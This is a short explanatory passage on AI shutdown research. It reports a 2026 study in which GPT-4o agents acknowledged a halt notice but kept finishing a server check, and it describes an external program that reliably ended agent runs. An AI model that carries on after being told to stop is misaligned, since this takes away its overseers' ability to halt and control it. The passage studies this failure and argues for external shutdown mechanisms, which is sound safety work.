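These precautions make a learned response more likely to last, but they can't guarantee it. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, sent a halt notice to agents partway through a routine server check. Two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, carried on in all 40 trials. In half of those trials, the notice arrived as a message in the conversation, and the agents acknowledged it every time but still finished the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its trials.

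Munirathinam then added a program outside the model that watched for the notice and ended the agent's run. It worked in all 120 trials across six models, whereas only 23% of the agents stopped when the decision was left to them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly advises developers to build shutdown mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning. Further training can't erode such a mechanism through decay or interference, because it contains none of the model's weights.
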